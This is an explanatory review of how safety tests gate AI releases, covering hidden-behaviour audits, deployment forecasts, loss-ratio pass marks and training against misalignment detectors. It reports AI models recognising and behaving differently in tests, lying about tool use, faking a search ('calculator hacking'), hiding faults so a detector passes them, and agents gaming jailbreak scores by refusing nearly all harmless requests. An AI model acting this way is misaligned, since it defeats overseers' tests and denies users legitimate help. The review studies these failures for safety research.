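Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *AuditBench*. They took 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and built each into a model in four different ways, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

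The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The way the researchers built the models mattered about as much. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the construction that was easiest for the agent and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours in both. Success varied even more by behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64.

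If the gate in the running example had the 51.3% detection rate and still failed 10% of safe systems, unsafe systems would make up 12% of those that pass. At the 22.2% rate they would make up 18%, only slightly less than the 20% before any testing. The 10% is an assumption. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and an agent that must make ten guesses would make ten about a harmless model too. One tool, meant to steer the models towards honesty, often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%.

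### Built models and real ones

No one knows which of the four constructions is most like a future unsafe model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark using only one of them could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder cases. They also point out that brief, narrow training may leave traces that make an added behaviour easier to find than a fault that emerged gradually over the whole of training. Other features of these experiments made detection harder, since the agent in *AuditBench* ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic's auditor had only two hours. But a detection rate measured on built models is more likely to be too high if real unsafe models recognise tests and behave differently in them, while the built ones don't.

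Models can recognise tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's usual evaluations with real ChatGPT conversations. In each fresh session, they gave GPT-5.2 one transcript of its own behaviour and asked whether it came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Depending on the group of evaluations, the model classified 98.9% to 100% of the evaluation transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations.

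A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 26.8% of runs testing for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), 0.018% of real conversations, and no tests of pure ability such as mathematics. Noticing a test also doesn't prove that the model behaved differently because of it. Williams and colleagues had another model judge from the reasoning whether noticing the test influenced decisions, and it found an influence more often in the scheming tests than in simulated use.

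Even a few models that act on this ability could make a gate much less effective. Suppose that an evaluation catches 80% of built models, but that a quarter of the 200 unsafe candidates behave well whenever they recognise a test. The evaluation then catches none of these 50 and 120 of the other 150. Its real detection rate is 60%, so 80 unsafe systems pass instead of 40, and 50 of those 80 are persistent misses.

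### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues also tried to avoid artificial tests. They took ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using tools. After release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model, so the researchers could compare each forecast with the outcome. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

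The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered three hypotheses and their forecasts in advance. They revised the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict more accurately than simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model. The data didn't support this, as the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). The researchers also expected the simulation to beat estimates based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It was closer in 6 of the 9 categories where they could compare the two (p = 0.047), but they don't count this as confirmation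 because they had corrected mistakes in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

The remaining hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found none. Concluding that the hypothesis held assumes the audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and the evidence for that is thin. In a retrospective test, the audit found the one new misbehaviour known from these releases, *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

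The simulation predicted large changes better than the Challenging Prompts did. Across three releases, 13 of the 27 comparable rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of those 13, and the Challenging Prompts got it right for 7. Across all 27 rates, the simulation got 20 right and the Challenging Prompts got 16. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

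| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer who saw the first forecast before release would have known that lying about tools was about to triple. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and a gate with a pass mark of 10 per 100,000 would have easily cleared the model. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, the kind of error that leads to false clearances.

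Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT environment. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, a separate system for generating replies, but they can learn how much that helps only from forecasts for later models. Selective labels affect this method too, because OpenAI can check a forecast only if it releases the model.

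Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they were based on recent private data. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

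The main forecasts cover only part of what people do with these models. They exclude business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly. They also exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, though a separate experiment on employees' coding sessions produced simulations that another model could barely distinguish from real ones. The forecasts can't include new uses that appear after release.

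Simulations are also likely to miss rare disasters. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This would still miss a danger that comes from a new ability if nothing in the old conversations prompts the model to use it.

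## How strict should the pass mark be?

A stricter pass mark blocks more unsafe systems and also more safe ones, because the two groups' test scores overlap. The table shows five possible pass marks for the running example of 1,000 candidates, 200 of them unsafe. The middle row is the evaluation used so far. The other rows assume that the scores of safe and unsafe systems follow two bell curves of equal width.

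| Pass mark | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False clearances | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 42% | 1% | 116 | 8 |
| Lenient | 68% | 5% | 64 | 40 |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | 40 | 80 |
| Strict | 90% | 20% | 20 | 160 |
| Very strict | 97% | 40% | 6 | 320 |

Each step to a stricter pass mark adds more false blocks per false clearance prevented than the step before. Going from the moderate mark to the strict one prevents 20 false clearances and adds 80 false blocks, or 4 for each clearance prevented. Going from strict to very strict prevents 14 and adds 160, or more than 11 for each clearance prevented. A developer who considers a false clearance ten times as bad as a false block should therefore choose the strict mark. Reducing both kinds of error at once would require a better evaluation.

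### The loss-ratio rule

Let q be the probability that a candidate is unsafe, given everything the gatekeeper knows about it. Count the loss from a false block as 1 and the loss from a false clearance as L, so that L is the loss ratio. Releasing the candidate has an expected loss of q × L, and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − q. Releasing is no worse than blocking when q × L ≤ 1 − q. Dividing both sides by L × (1 − q) gives

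q / (1 − q) ≤ 1 / L

The left side is the odds that the candidate is unsafe. To minimise expected loss, the gatekeeper should release it only if those odds are at most 1 divided by the loss ratio.

In the running example, the odds that a candidate is unsafe are 1 to 4 before any testing. L is how many times worse a false clearance is than a false block, so without an evaluation the gatekeeper should release everything if L is below 4 and nothing if it is above 4. After one pass the odds are 1 to 18, which justifies release only if L is below 18. After a fail they are 2 to 1, which justifies release only if L is below 0.5. The evaluation can therefore change the decision only when L is between 0.5 and 18. If L is 100 and this is the only evidence, the gatekeeper should block all 1,000 candidates and needn't run the test.

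The odds of 1 to 18 are an average over all systems that pass. A system that barely passed is more likely to be unsafe than one that passed easily, so a gatekeeper who can see the scores should apply the rule to each score separately. This is why the strict mark is better than the moderate one when L is 10, even though the average system that passes the moderate mark satisfies the rule.

L also has to be the average loss from the unsafe systems that pass, which may differ from the average for all unsafe systems. Suppose that releasing a marginal system, one slightly over the risk limit, is as bad as 2 false blocks, and releasing a dangerous system, one far over the limit, is as bad as 100. If 35 marginal and 5 dangerous systems pass, the average loss is about 14, and the gatekeeper should release the systems that pass. If those numbers are reversed, the average is about 88, and the gatekeeper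 should block them all.

### How many clean trials the rule requires

Suppose a regulator considers clearing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify clearance, a clean result must lower those odds to 1 to 100. Kaur puts this target into the sample-size formula, again assuming that a safe model does harm half as often as an unsafe one. The regulator needs 915 clean trials if an unsafe model does harm once in 100 trials, 9,204 if it does harm once in 1,000, and 92,097 if it does harm once in 10,000. The largest test suite Kaur examined is big enough only for the most common of these harms.

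The required number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the loss ratio. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the loss ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the requirement by half, from 9,204 trials to 13,806. Making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the requirement by ten. At the original harm rate and loss ratio, lowering the base rate from 50% to 20% reduces the requirement from 9,204 trials to 6,433. So two people can roughly agree on how large the test should be even if their loss ratios differ by a factor of ten, but not if their estimates of the harm rate differ by that much.

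### When more testing is worth the cost

A gatekeeper can also delay the decision and gather more evidence. Suppose a second evaluation has the same error rates as the first one in the running example, and its errors are independent of the first's. Of the 760 systems that passed the first evaluation, 8 unsafe and 648 safe ones pass the second, while 32 unsafe and 72 safe ones fail it.

If L is 30, releasing all 760 systems does as much harm as 1,200 false blocks, and blocking them all produces 720 false blocks. Testing them again and releasing those that pass does as much harm as 312 false blocks (8 × 30 for the unsafe systems released, plus 72 for the safe systems blocked). That is 408 fewer than blocking them all, or about 0.54 per system tested. The second evaluation is therefore worthwhile if the burden of running it, including the delay to safe systems, is less than about half a false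 block per system.

The saving is largest, at 0.66 per system, when L is 18 and the gatekeeper would be indifferent between releasing and blocking without a second evaluation. The second evaluation can't change the decision if L is below 2.25, because the gatekeeper should then release even a system that fails it, or if L is above 81, because even a system that passes should then be blocked. It is also useless if the 40 unsafe systems are persistent misses, because it catches none of them and blocks 72 more safe ones.

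Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, tested a policy of gathering more evidence whenever a benchmark leaves a decision open. They look for candidates that have the same benchmark results but call for different decisions. If such candidates exist, no new analysis of those results can tell them apart, so someone has to measure something else.

In Mansouri and Arai's main materials example, the benchmark evidence was a set of predictions of each material's formation energy, a measure of its stability. The decision depended on whether the material's band gap, a different property that affects how it conducts electricity, was above a limit. Deciding every case from the predictions gave the wrong answer for 20.3% of materials. Under the alternative policy, Mansouri and Arai used the predictions to decide only the 2.46% of cases in which the evidence seemed clear. For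 the rest, they looked up the recorded band gap as if they had measured it. Wrong decisions fell to 0.128%. The policy had a lower total loss if the loss from making one measurement was less than 20.7% of the loss from a wrong decision.

In a toxicology example, the same policy reduced the error rate from 1.19% to 0.027%, but the measurements were worthwhile only if each cost less than 1.18% of the loss from a false decision. When a gate rarely makes mistakes, further testing of nearly every candidate is worthwhile only if each test costs very little.

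These results don't apply directly to AI safety because the data came from toxicology, materials science and a small test of image classifiers. Mansouri and Arai also treated the recorded band gap as the correct answer, so every case they sent for measurement was decided correctly. No safety evaluation shows conclusively whether a model is unsafe, so errors would remain more common after further testing of AI models than they were after measurement of the materials.

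The choice of extra measurement mattered in these examples too. When Mansouri and Arai could add only one measurement, adding the one most relevant to the band gap let them decide 72.0% of cases, with 0.54% false decisions. Adding one that resembled the original benchmark let them decide 15.1%, with 3.69% false decisions. The setup explains part of this difference, since the most relevant measurement was itself another calculation of the band gap.

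### Putting a price on a false clearance

The loss-ratio rule needs an estimate of the harm from a false clearance, and companies' thresholds seldom provide one. The thresholds also differ between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how two companies' policies applied to models tested on a simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI added safeguards because it classed the model as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold.

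Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They apply this to ten types of cyberattack, count only the harm that AI adds, and multiply by a factor for how widely the model is available. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through an API (an interface for other software), 2 if anyone can download it, and close to 0 if only the developer's staff can use it.

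For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm per success. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview would increase attempts by 10% and that 60% of the added attempts would succeed, based on its results in the simulated attack. That gives $12 billion of added harm a year. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion with public access.

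They compare this with $1 billion, the figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risks. Safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to get below that figure. The comparison is rough because the law's figure applies to damage from a single incident, while theirs is an annual total.

Most of the inputs are Anterola and colleagues' own assumptions, which they call "author-calibrated priors". The starting point, a worldwide cybercrime cost of $500 billion a year, comes from an outside estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for the ten attack types to add up to that total, and they give no source for the availability factors.

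The conclusion about public access is fairly robust to these assumptions. The added harm is still $13.6 billion at the low end of the range for cybercrime costs, and the central estimate would fall below $1 billion only if the assumed increases in attempts were all about 68 times too high. The conclusion about access limited to vetted customers is much weaker. The estimate of $0.32 billion would exceed the $1 billion reference figure if the unsourced factors were a little over three times too low.

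A more serious problem for a deployment gate is that the estimate depends little on how the model performs in the test. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, scams and other attacks that need little skill. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still have an estimate of $49.9 billion, so it would exceed the limit, as Mythos Preview does.

The calculation also leaves out AI's benefits for defenders. If they could use AI to cancel out all of the added low-skill crime, the estimate for Mythos Preview would still be about $18 billion, but the estimate for the model that never completed the attack would fall to about $0.25 billion. Whether the two models fall on opposite sides of the limit therefore depends on how much AI helps defenders, which the test doesn't measure.

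Anterola and colleagues say that their calculation should inform the choice of thresholds, not decide releases. They propose no number for biological weapons, because there have been too few attacks to calibrate one. Their calculation supplies only one of the two losses in the loss ratio. A gatekeeper also needs the loss from a false block, including the benefits that people would miss, and a fixed limit of $1 billion does not account for it.

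The minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for cybersecurity doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards if the lower confidence limit for the model's rate of completing the simulated attack was above zero. This is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the requirement, but under the exact method they specify, any success puts the limit above zero. A model that completes the attack once in 20 attempts on average would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 runs and a 99% chance in 100. The threshold is therefore stricter when there are more runs, though testers are required to fix the number in advance.

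### How the gatekeeper's incentives move the mark

A gatekeeper may estimate both losses well but bear only part of them. Suppose the loss ratio for society is 100, but a developer would bear a tenth of the harm from a false clearance and all of the loss from a false block, so its own loss ratio is 10. After one pass in the running example, the odds are 1 to 18. The developer gains by releasing the system at those odds, but release is in society's interest only if the odds are at most 1 to 100.

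Users usually lose something from a false block too. If the developer bore only half of that loss, its own loss ratio would be 20, and it would block the system. Its pass mark is too lenient when it bears a smaller share of the harm than of the loss from a false block. That seems likely for catastrophic harm, because the damage could far exceed what the developer can pay.

Competition can lower the pass mark even for a developer that cares about everyone's losses. Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra AI* reports Anthropic's reasons for scaling back its pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while rivals keep releasing systems with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Under the loss-ratio rule, this supports a lower pass mark, because blocking a system prevents less harm if a rival will soon release a similar one. But every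 developer can make this argument, and if they all act on it, all their pass marks fall. Anterola and colleagues expect similar pressure when companies can't check one another's thresholds, and they propose common minimum thresholds to reduce it.

A regulator has different incentives. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models one whose critics learn a product's true quality after she has made her decision. She knows the best and worst possible cases but can't assign probabilities to them. She chooses what share of the market to open to the product, from 0 to 1. Call that share y, the harm from full approval in the worst case B, and the benefit from full approval in the best case G. If the product turns out badly, critics blame her for a loss of y × B. If it turns out well, they blame her for a missed benefit of (1 − y) × G. She makes the larger of these as small as possible by setting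 them equal, which gives

y = G / (G + B)

If the worst-case harm is nine times the best-case benefit, the regulator in the model opens a tenth of the market. In the running example, a gatekeeper who followed the loss-ratio rule with L at 9 would release a system fully after one pass, because 9 is below the cutoff of 18. Delaying approval has the same effect in the model as opening a smaller share of the market, so the model predicts that regulators will delay even when they expect no new information.

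Malladi illustrates this with a story from Henry Miller, a former scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration. Miller's team was ready to recommend approval of a new type of insulin after four months. His supervisor refused, because if anything later went wrong, people would say that the agency had rushed. Malladi also cites research on the agency's review times. After companies had submitted all their evidence, reviews took from a week to 82 months, although the agency approved almost every drug at this stage. These delays are consistent with the model but don't prove it, since a heavy workload could also cause them.

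A regulator's strictness depends on which mistakes her critics can see. The economist Milton Friedman argued that regulators worry only about approving bad products. Patient groups have since made it easier to see when the regulator holds back a good drug. Malladi assumes that a product's quality becomes known even if the regulator rejects it, for example because another country approves it. That may not happen with a blocked AI model. If nobody uses it anywhere, nobody can blame the regulator for blocking a safe system, so G falls towards zero, and so does the share of the market she opens.

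### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on a possible danger before it had conclusive evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that recent tests of Astra, then unreleased, had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On 6 August the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. This was a preliminary assessment, not a classification (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), but OpenAI still paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model.

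A developer that takes precautions whenever it can't rule out a danger will have many false alarms. The loss-ratio rule can still justify this, because a temporary pause usually does much less harm than a block. Suppose failing to contain a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as a false block, and an unnecessary pause is a tenth as bad as a false block. The loss ratio for the pause is then 200, so the developer should pause whenever the odds of danger are above 1 to 200.

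Delaying Astra had a downside. Mint reports that OpenAI had just published the model's solutions to ten mathematics problems that had each been open for at least a decade. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, chief executive Sam Altman still wanted to make the model generally available because he didn't think keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was a good strategy.

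OpenAI gathered more evidence in the following weeks. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, so by the company's own measure this was not a false alarm. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released the model by 4 September. The Critical rating required stronger safeguards but didn't forbid release.

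We can't tell from one correct alarm how often this approach gives false ones. Earlier cases don't help much, because the evidence stayed unclear. Anterola and colleagues recount that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it was still applying that precaution to new models in April 2026. A developer can keep such a precaution in place indefinitely without learning whether the original alarm was false.

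The approach also becomes stricter as evaluations become less informative. If the loss ratio is 100 in the running example, a passing system's odds of being unsafe, 1 to 18, are still too high to rule out the danger, so every candidate triggers precautions whatever its result. Something similar can happen when models become too capable for a test. Anterola and colleagues note that frontier models already score near the maximum on one set of questions about planning biological attacks, so those questions can no longer show that a new model is below a threshold. The developer then has to build a harder test or take precautions with every new model.

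## What happens when a developer revises a failed system and tests it again?

A developer whose candidate fails will usually try again. It can discard the candidate and train a new one without using the test result to shape it, which is called *resampling*, or it can change the failed candidate until it passes. A pass may be much weaker evidence of safety if the developer changed a failed candidate to get it than if it resampled.

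In the running example, 240 of the 1,000 candidates fail. If the developers replace each of these by resampling until one passes, they release 1,000 systems, of which 5.3% are unsafe. This is the same share as among the candidates that passed the first time, but the number of unsafe releases rises from 40 to about 53. If the developers instead adjust the 240 failed systems just enough to pass, without making any of them safer, they release all 200 unsafe systems, or 20% of the total, the same as they would with no gate.

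### Resampling and training against the test

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, makes this argument with a worked example. In the example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an *aligned* AI, one that has the goals its developers intend, but nine in ten of the ideas produce a misaligned AI. The developer also has a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, for aligned and misaligned AIs alike.

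Suppose the developer trains an AI with a random idea from the list, tests it at the end, and starts again with another idea if it fails. Before the test, the odds of misalignment are 9 to 1. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of candidates pass, the developer needs between five and six attempts on average.

The other strategy is to train against the test. The developer adds a penalty for failing it to the *loss function*, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The post assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that any misaligned AI that fails is very similar to a misaligned one that passes in the numbers that training adjusts, and that the same is true of aligned AIs. A small adjustment can then avoid the penalty without changing whether the AI is aligned. Almost every AI passes, and the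 chance that one is aligned stays near 10%.

The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, as long as each attempt is an independent draw from the same list. The 10% figure is a conjecture about how training would respond to the penalty, which the post acknowledges is "not quite a mathematical question". Training might produce the small adjustment that hides the problem, or a larger change that removes it.

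The post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, so whoever succeeds probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. The first person to walk past looks up the translation and claims the money, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

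Even resampling helps little if the test is poor or aligned AIs are very rare. If 1% of candidates are aligned and an aligned AI is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a candidate that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The post suggests combining several independent tests. In the original example, passing two such tests instead of one would raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%, but only 9% of candidates would pass both, so the developer would need about 11 attempts.

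### When training on the test can help

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects the general rule that a developer should never train on its test. It points out that the odds after a pass depend on two things, both of which can change with the method of training:

odds of misalignment after a pass = odds of misalignment under that method × likelihood ratio of a pass under that method

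In the original example, resampling gives even odds (9 × 1/9) that an AI that passes is aligned. If training on the test makes it useless, so that every AI passes and the likelihood ratio is 1, the developer still does better than by resampling if the training raises the share of aligned AIs above 50%. If misaligned AIs are a third as likely to pass as aligned ones, a likelihood ratio of one third, the share only has to rise above 25%.

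The reply gives a reason why that share might rise. Early in training, an AI may be too weak to fake good behaviour, so a penalty could change its values before they become fixed. The same penalty might only teach a more capable AI with fixed values to fake good behaviour. This is a hypothesis too, and the reply offers no experiment to support it. Training on the wrong test could also make things worse. If a developer rewards an AI for admitting few mistakes, a mostly aligned AI that reports its mistakes honestly scores badly, while a misaligned one can score well by denying them.

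Cost also limits how many times a developer can discard a failed AI and train another. In the reply's example, each training run costs $10 billion, which few developers could afford to spend repeatedly. With an 18% pass rate, a developer that can afford three runs has a 55% chance that none produces an AI that passes. It then has to give up or consider releasing an AI that failed, which in this example has only about a 1% chance of being aligned.

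The line between training and testing is also less clear than the post assumes, because ordinary training already rewards behaviour similar to what safety tests measure. For example, OpenAI used user ratings in both the training reward and the A/B test for its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

### Ideas that fail together

A commenter on the original post questioned the assumption that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working, because alignment might be easy enough that many ideas work or so hard that almost none do. The post's author agreed, but thought testing would still help in the easy case because some ideas would still fail.

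Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do, so the average is still 10%. If 20% work, 26% of candidates pass the test and 69% of those that pass are aligned. If none work, 10% of candidates still pass, and all of those are misaligned. A developer that keeps resampling will eventually get a pass in either case, so its chance of ending up with an aligned AI is half of 69%, or 35%.

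The chance also depends on how long the pass took.

| Attempt on which the first pass came | Chance that the AI is aligned |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50% |
| 3rd | 44% |
| 5th | 38% |
| 10th | 21% |
| 20th | 4% |

Nine failures followed by a pass have a probability of 1.7% if a fifth of the ideas work and 3.9% if none do. This record therefore lowers the chance that any of the ideas work from 50% to 31%. If a fifth of them do work, a pass is correct 69% of the time, so the figure for the tenth attempt is 69% of 31%, or 21%. If the ideas were independent, the figure would be 50% in every row.

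*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that each failure should lower the developer's estimate of the share of its ideas that work. It says the ideas' chances of success are likely to be strongly correlated in practice, because successive training runs often differ only in a few settings and even quite different ideas come from the same research community. It recommends using a good test on runs that the developer never intends to release, to identify and drop bad ideas.

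Limiting the number of attempts also helps. If the developer gives up after five failures, it releases something 59% of the time, and the released AI has a 45% chance of being aligned instead of 35%. A regulator who sees only the test report for the candidate that passed can't make any of these corrections, because the report is the same whether the pass came on the first attempt or the twentieth. The developer would have to disclose the failed attempts too.

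### Revisions that use the test results

In practice, developers do something between resampling and training directly against the test. When a candidate fails, they look at what it did wrong, change the training data or method, and test again. The original post acknowledges that machine learning researchers normally use earlier test scores to choose what to try next. This can fit their models to the test, but the author considers that a much smaller problem than training on the test directly. The more a developer learns from each failure, the closer the process gets to training against the test. A developer who knows only that a candidate failed has little to work with, while one who has a full set of harmful transcripts can see exactly which behaviour to suppress.

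The outcome depends on how many of the unsafe systems the revision repairs. In the running example, 240 systems failed, 160 of them unsafe. Suppose that all 240 pass after revision, that the safe ones stay safe, and that the revision either repairs each unsafe system or just hides its problem.

| Treatment of the 240 failed systems | Unsafe share of their replacements or revised versions | Unsafe share of all 1,000 releases |
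|---|---|---|
| Revision that repairs none of the unsafe ones | 67% | 20% |
| Revision that repairs half | 33% | 12% |
| Revision that repairs 90% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Resampling | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Developers have to repair about 92% of the unsafe systems for revision to do as well as resampling, which means testing a new candidate instead. Revision starts at a disadvantage because two thirds of failed systems are unsafe, compared with a fifth of new candidates. Resampling works less well if new candidates share the old one's faults, as they might when the same team builds them from the same data.

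The share of revised systems that are actually repaired depends on the test. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that a developer can study ways of removing misalignment by revising or training against a detector, and that this is more useful when the detector is more robust. But rerunning the same test can't show whether a revision repaired a system, because a repaired system and one that hides its fault both pass. To find out, the developer needs a different test that wasn't used in the revision.

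### An experiment with automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to revise models in this way on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme. The agents worked on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, received scores from a separate evaluator, and used them to choose its next method. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results.

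The agents never saw the test questions, so they couldn't train on them, but they could keep whatever raised the score. For each fault, the score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one of them. Depending on the fault, the best method closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the original model on another benchmark that was hidden from the agents.

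The results were much worse when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. Chen and colleagues tried this with *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in the data it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark it was chosen for. On three other benchmarks, it closed 69% of the gap on one, closed 2% on another, and made the model 12% worse on the last.

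In a repeat of the exercise for jailbreaks, three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark. But on three benchmarks that a team hadn't worked on, its winning method changed the average score by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything, and one model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. These methods would have looked like the best ones if a separate check for excessive refusals hadn't ruled them out.

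This supports part of the original post's conjecture, since revising against one narrow test often improved little except the score on that test. Revising against several tests at once led to improvements that carried over, so the conjecture also depends on how easy the test is to circumvent. However, all ten faults were ones that small models show openly, so the results may not apply to a model that recognises tests and hides its faults. A more direct experiment would start with models whose hidden faults are known, like the 56 in *AuditBench*, train them against one detection tool, and measure whether other tools then miss faults that remain.

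### The inflated score of the best candidate

A developer that tries many versions and releases the one with the best safety score should expect that score to be too high. A version's score depends partly on how safe it is and partly on luck or how well it happens to suit the test, and the top-scoring version has usually benefited from both.

Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates whose safety scores have a correlation of 0.5 with their true safety, and both follow bell curves. On average, the best of the 20 scores is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The top scorer's expected true safety is the correlation times that score, or about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the top scorer is still better than choosing at random, but its score overstates its safety. With 150 candidates, the top score averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the top scorer's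 true safety about 1.3, so a longer search tends to produce a safer system but a more misleading score.

Testing the winner again corrects only for random variation between runs. If that variation accounted for the entire gap between scores and true safety, the winner's score would drop from 1.9 standard deviations above the mean to an average of about 0.5, and the developer would notice. If the gap arose because the test measures the wrong thing, the second score would be 1.9 again, and the developer would have more confidence in a figure that is just as wrong.

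Chen and colleagues warn that their best scores are too high because each was the highest of roughly 150. They also checked how much the winning methods had gained outside the benchmarks, using Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour in another. Petri played no part in choosing the methods. The table gives the audit scores for four methods from different points in the ranking. Lower scores are safer.

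| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, the winning method did no better than the middle-ranked one, and for prompt injection it did only slightly better. Either an inflated winning score or small models that can't get any safer with half an hour of training would produce this pattern. Chen and colleagues leave open which explanation is right because they audited only four methods for each of two faults.

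In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap in safety scores. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on the Petri audit, which was also used to measure the result. Part of the 65% may therefore come from luck or from fitting the audit, and the real difference between the two versions could be larger than seven percentage points.

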